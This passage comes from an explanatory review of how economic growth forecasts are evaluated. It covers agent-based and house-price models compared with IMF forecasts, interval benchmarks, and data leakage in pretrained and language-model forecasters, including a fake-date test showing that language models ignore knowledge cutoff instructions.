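On a common series, the model does even better in the five chosen years, but a constant forecast of 2 percent also beats all seven institutions. Growth in those years was between 1.8 and 2.9 percent, so any forecaster who always expected healthy growth would have done well. Over all nine years, the model is the least accurate forecaster in the table, and the 2 percent rule is less accurate than the institutions.

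Jaraiz and Pinacho defend excluding 2012–15 by saying that the euro crisis disturbed those years and that all seven institutions made their largest errors then. The institutions' forecasts, as listed by Jaraiz, contradict the claim about errors. For 2012 every institution was within 0.3 points of the outcome, and for 2015 their average forecast was almost exact. Their average was much further off in 2011 and 2017, which are counted as normal years. The model's forecasts for 2012 and 2015 were both about two points too high.

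The model's forecasts for the nine years have a correlation of about −0.4 with actual growth. With so few years, that could be chance, but it is no evidence that the tables help distinguish good years from bad ones. A constant forecast of 2.6 percent, the model's own average, would have been slightly more accurate.

The model also had better data than the institutions. They published their forecasts between October and December, when nobody could have had a complete input–output table for the current year. The model's tables all come from one edition, so the early ones include years of later revisions. For the share of wealth that households spend, the model uses Austria's value for 2019, the last year of the test.

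A formal test still cannot establish that the model forecasts less accurately than the IMF. With squared errors over the nine years, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is about 1.5 in the IMF's favour. The small-sample correction lowers it to 1.2, below the 2.3 needed for significance. Jaraiz acknowledges that such tests have little power here. The results for other countries are stronger evidence against the model. In Germany, it overpredicted growth in all nine years, by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

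*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier model of Austria that seems to do much better. Jaraiz reports an MAE of 0.51 for it over the same nine years, lower than that of any of the seven institutions. However, that version of the model takes the paths of exports, imports and government consumption as inputs instead of forecasting them. Austria's trade exceeds its GDP, so knowing exports in advance would make growth much easier to forecast. Poledna and colleagues tested the model against statistical and theoretical models, not against the IMF's forecasts.

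### House prices against the IMF

*Financial-cycle ratios and multi-year predictions of GDP*, by Moramarco (2021), reports a much larger gain in accuracy over the IMF. Moramarco tested 262 economic indicators, one at a time, as predictors of US GDP one, three and five years ahead. The two that stood out were the ratio of house prices to the average rent of the past ten years and the ratio of unincorporated businesses' debts to their income. The table gives the RMSE, in percent, for GDP growth over the whole period, derived from the published ratios for 1990–2017. The naive benchmark is an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past.

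| Horizon | IMF | House prices to rents | Business debt to income | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 5 years | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

At five years, the IMF's errors are nearly twice as large as those of the house price model, but much of this gap may come from the design of the test. Moramarco followed good practice by estimating the models step by step, using only observations from before each forecast. However, those observations all come from the June 2018 data vintage, so the models were estimated on revised figures, while the IMF had to rely on first estimates.

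The choice of predictors is a bigger problem, because nobody in 1990 knew which two of the 262 would turn out best by 2017. Moramarco's average of the forecasts from all the indicators was no better than the autoregression at three and five years. Weights based on the data available at each date did not help either. A forecaster at the time who had all these indicators but did not favour any of them would apparently have gained little.

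The comparison also puts the IMF at a disadvantage. The WEO forecasts growth in annual average GDP, but Moramarco applies those rates to fourth-quarter GDP. If an economy stops growing at the turn of the year, annual growth can still be about 0.75 percent, as in the earlier example, while fourth-quarter GDP is the same as a year before. A perfect WEO forecast would then count as 0.75 points too high. This matters most at the one-year horizon, where the IMF's RMSE is only 1.5.

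The sample is also smaller than it seems. The models make a new forecast every quarter, but 28 years contain fewer than six non-overlapping five-year periods. The significance tests compare the two ratios with the autoregression, not with the IMF's forecasts.

Moramarco also plots the IMF's autumn 2007 forecasts alongside what the two models, estimated on data up to mid-2007, would have predicted for the crisis. This comparison favours a house price ratio, because the slump began in housing and Moramarco chose both the ratio and the episode afterwards. Moramarco's more persuasive finding is that the ratios also performed well in periods that did not depend on the crisis. This fits Turner's finding that housing and credit indicators could have predicted some of the OECD's errors. Moramarco does not report a regression of the IMF's errors on the house price ratio with real-time data, which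 would show whether the ratio adds to the IMF's forecast.

### A benchmark for probabilities

Most institutions' main forecast is a single number, but a new model may produce a range or a set of probabilities. In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) turn the IMF's WEO forecasts into ranges that can serve as a benchmark for such a model. For each country and horizon, they find the value that a given share of the IMF's past absolute errors did not exceed. The range extends from the new forecast minus this value to the new forecast plus this value.

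Suppose the last ten errors, ignoring their signs, were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.3 and 5.0 points. Eight of the ten were no larger than 1.4, so a forecast of 1.5 percent gets an 80 percent range from 0.1 to 2.9 percent. If the worst error had been 8.0 instead of 5.0, the range would be the same, although the RMSE would rise from 1.9 to 2.7. The method can therefore keep years like 2020 in the sample without letting them dominate. If the range for a longer horizon is narrower than the range for a shorter one, Becker and colleagues average the two.

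To compare ranges, they use the interval score, which rewards narrow ranges and punishes misses. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability τ, it is

$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{1-\tau}\times(\text{distance by which the outcome lies outside the range})$$

Lower scores are better. The range in the example scores 2.8 if growth falls inside it and 12.8 if growth is −0.9 percent, one point below the range. In the evaluation, the simple ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should and scored similarly to or better than more complex time series models. A new probabilistic model should at least match them, since they require only the WEO and its forecasting record.

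The method's obvious weakness is that it treats overpredictions and underpredictions as equally likely, whereas G7 growth falls further in slumps than it rises in booms. A model that warned of downturns could therefore beat the benchmark at the lower edge of the range. Becker and colleagues considered using the errors with their signs, but with so few observations the resulting range sometimes excluded the forecast itself. Showing that a new model does better would take many years of forecasts. Even over 23 years, an 80 percent range should contain about 18 outcomes, and any number from 15 to 22 would be compatible with that.

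### Machine learning and short histories

Machine-learning models can find complicated patterns, but they need many examples, and a country with quarterly accounts since 1995 has only about 125 observations of GDP. *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025) finds that traditional models tend to estimate current GDP growth better than machine-learning models, and explains that complex algorithms fit the noise in such short series. The best machine-learning methods were simple linear ones that drop weak predictors or reduce their weight, and these could beat the traditional models.

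Pretrained time-series models are meant to get around the shortage. Developers train them on huge collections of series from many fields so that they learn general patterns such as trends, cycles and sudden breaks. A user can then supply the history of one series and get a forecast without further training. Jetwiriyanon and Susnjak (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, find that such models can match or beat classical ones on economic indicators. The pretrained models become less accurate during rapid shocks but recover faster than the classical ones.

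The usual backtest does not work for pretrained models. A classical model estimated on data up to 2007 contains no information about 2009. A model trained in 2025 may already have been trained on the figures for 2009, and withholding them from the test does not remove them from the model. Economists call this leakage. Carriero and colleagues describe a study in which Chronos-2, a leading pretrained model, beat a standard statistical model by the widest margin in crises. The study attributes this to linear models becoming unreliable when the economy changes abruptly. But leakage would produce the same pattern, because having the actual figures in the training data improves a forecast more for a crisis than for an ordinary year.

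Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST to rule out leakage. They first train a small model on about ten million artificial series, which contain no real data. They then adapt it to economic data using further artificial series, which they generate with standard statistical models estimated on the ALFRED vintage for each date. This second step takes nine minutes, so they can repeat it for every vintage. The model has about one million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 120 million for Chronos-2.

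In a real-time test on monthly US indicators, MACROCAST was more accurate than a simple autoregression for about 80 percent of the combinations of series and horizon. It also beat Chronos-2 in most direct comparisons, although Chronos-2's training data may have included the outcomes. A model can therefore forecast well without having been trained on the outcomes. However, the test does not include GDP or any institution's forecasts, and these counts do not show how much more accurate MACROCAST was. The people who designed the model also knew the economic history of the test period, whatever data it was trained on.

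### Models that have read about the future

This problem is worse for language models because they learn from text as well as data. A model built from internet text has been trained on thousands of accounts of the 2008 crisis, including explanations of why it happened. Researchers who test such a model on past years often simply tell it to ignore everything after the forecast date.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, tested whether a language model follows an instruction to use no knowledge from after a given date. They gave the model the latest US growth rate, inflation rate and central bank interest rate, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the request gave the true date, for example May 2005, and told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002. The other version kept the same figures and instruction but gave the date as February 2030. If the model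 followed the instruction, its forecasts should be the same in both versions.

They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test for growth, inflation and the interest rate. The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008, all three gave lower forecasts under the true date, usually because they associated the date with the beginning of a recession. Given those from May 2021, they predicted faster growth under the true date because they associated it with the recovery from the pandemic.

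In these examples, the models mostly used knowledge from before the forecast date that they should have ignored, not knowledge of the outcome. Eliseev and Seleznev found few explicit references to later events. One came from a second test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. When asked to predict inflation as of August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. But the written explanations are a poor guide to what knowledge a model used. DeepSeek's often looked reasonable, and only the comparison with the fake date raised suspicion.

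A model could also fail the test because it reacts to dates for a harmless reason. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev varied the fake date up to 2035 and found mostly smaller differences. Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but the model still failed when the true and fake dates had the same month. The test therefore gives good evidence that the instruction does not work for these models, all from 2025. It does not measure how much leakage inflates their apparent accuracy, and newer models may follow the instruction better.

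This casts doubt on comparisons based on past years. Carriero and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, in which a language model predicted inflation better than the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters at most horizons. That study relied on telling the model to ignore later data. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) has a language model play 2,368 experts and compares its forecasts with the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters over 50 quarterly rounds, from early 2013 to spring 2025. For a model whose training data ended in 2023, only the last six rounds would be a genuine test.

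Leakage can also help a model that only combines other people's forecasts. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), a language model weighted the answers to the same European survey and beat their simple average, especially one year ahead. The model may have identified which forecasters tend to be right. But if its training data included the actual growth figures, it could have favoured the right forecasters without being able to judge their reliability.

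### Tests that a model cannot have seen

The cleanest remedy is to test a model only on periods after its release. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer the release date to the official end of the training data, because models often contain information about events after that stated end. But this leaves very few forecasts to test. A model released in August 2025 could have made its first year-ahead forecast that autumn, for 2026, and the first full Austrian accounts for 2026 will not appear until autumn 2027.

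Researchers have also trained series of language models whose knowledge stops at a given year. These models can be tested on past periods without already knowing the outcomes. However, cost has so far kept them far smaller than the leading models, so the results may not carry over to those.

Even a test without leakage could be misleading, because a language model's training data contain much more about the policies, speeches and fears of 2015 than about those of the month in which it makes a real forecast. Access to current news can narrow that gap, but in a test on past dates, a search engine may return pages written after the forecast date and bring the leakage back.

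Registering live forecasts avoids most of these problems. The modeller publishes each time-stamped forecast and the rules for scoring it before the outcome is known, so revised data, convenient exclusions and memories of the outcome cannot affect the test. Becker and colleagues do this for their ranges, with preregistered forecasts and dated files in a public repository. A register for growth forecasts should also store the institution's latest forecast and the naive forecasts on the same day, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later.

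The Diebold–Mariano test needs many years of forecasts. The regression on the gap between the forecasts could give a useful answer much sooner, but language models rarely stay in use for even a few years before a newer version replaces them. A long record would therefore have to come from a fixed procedure, such as giving the newest model the same data and the same question every October.
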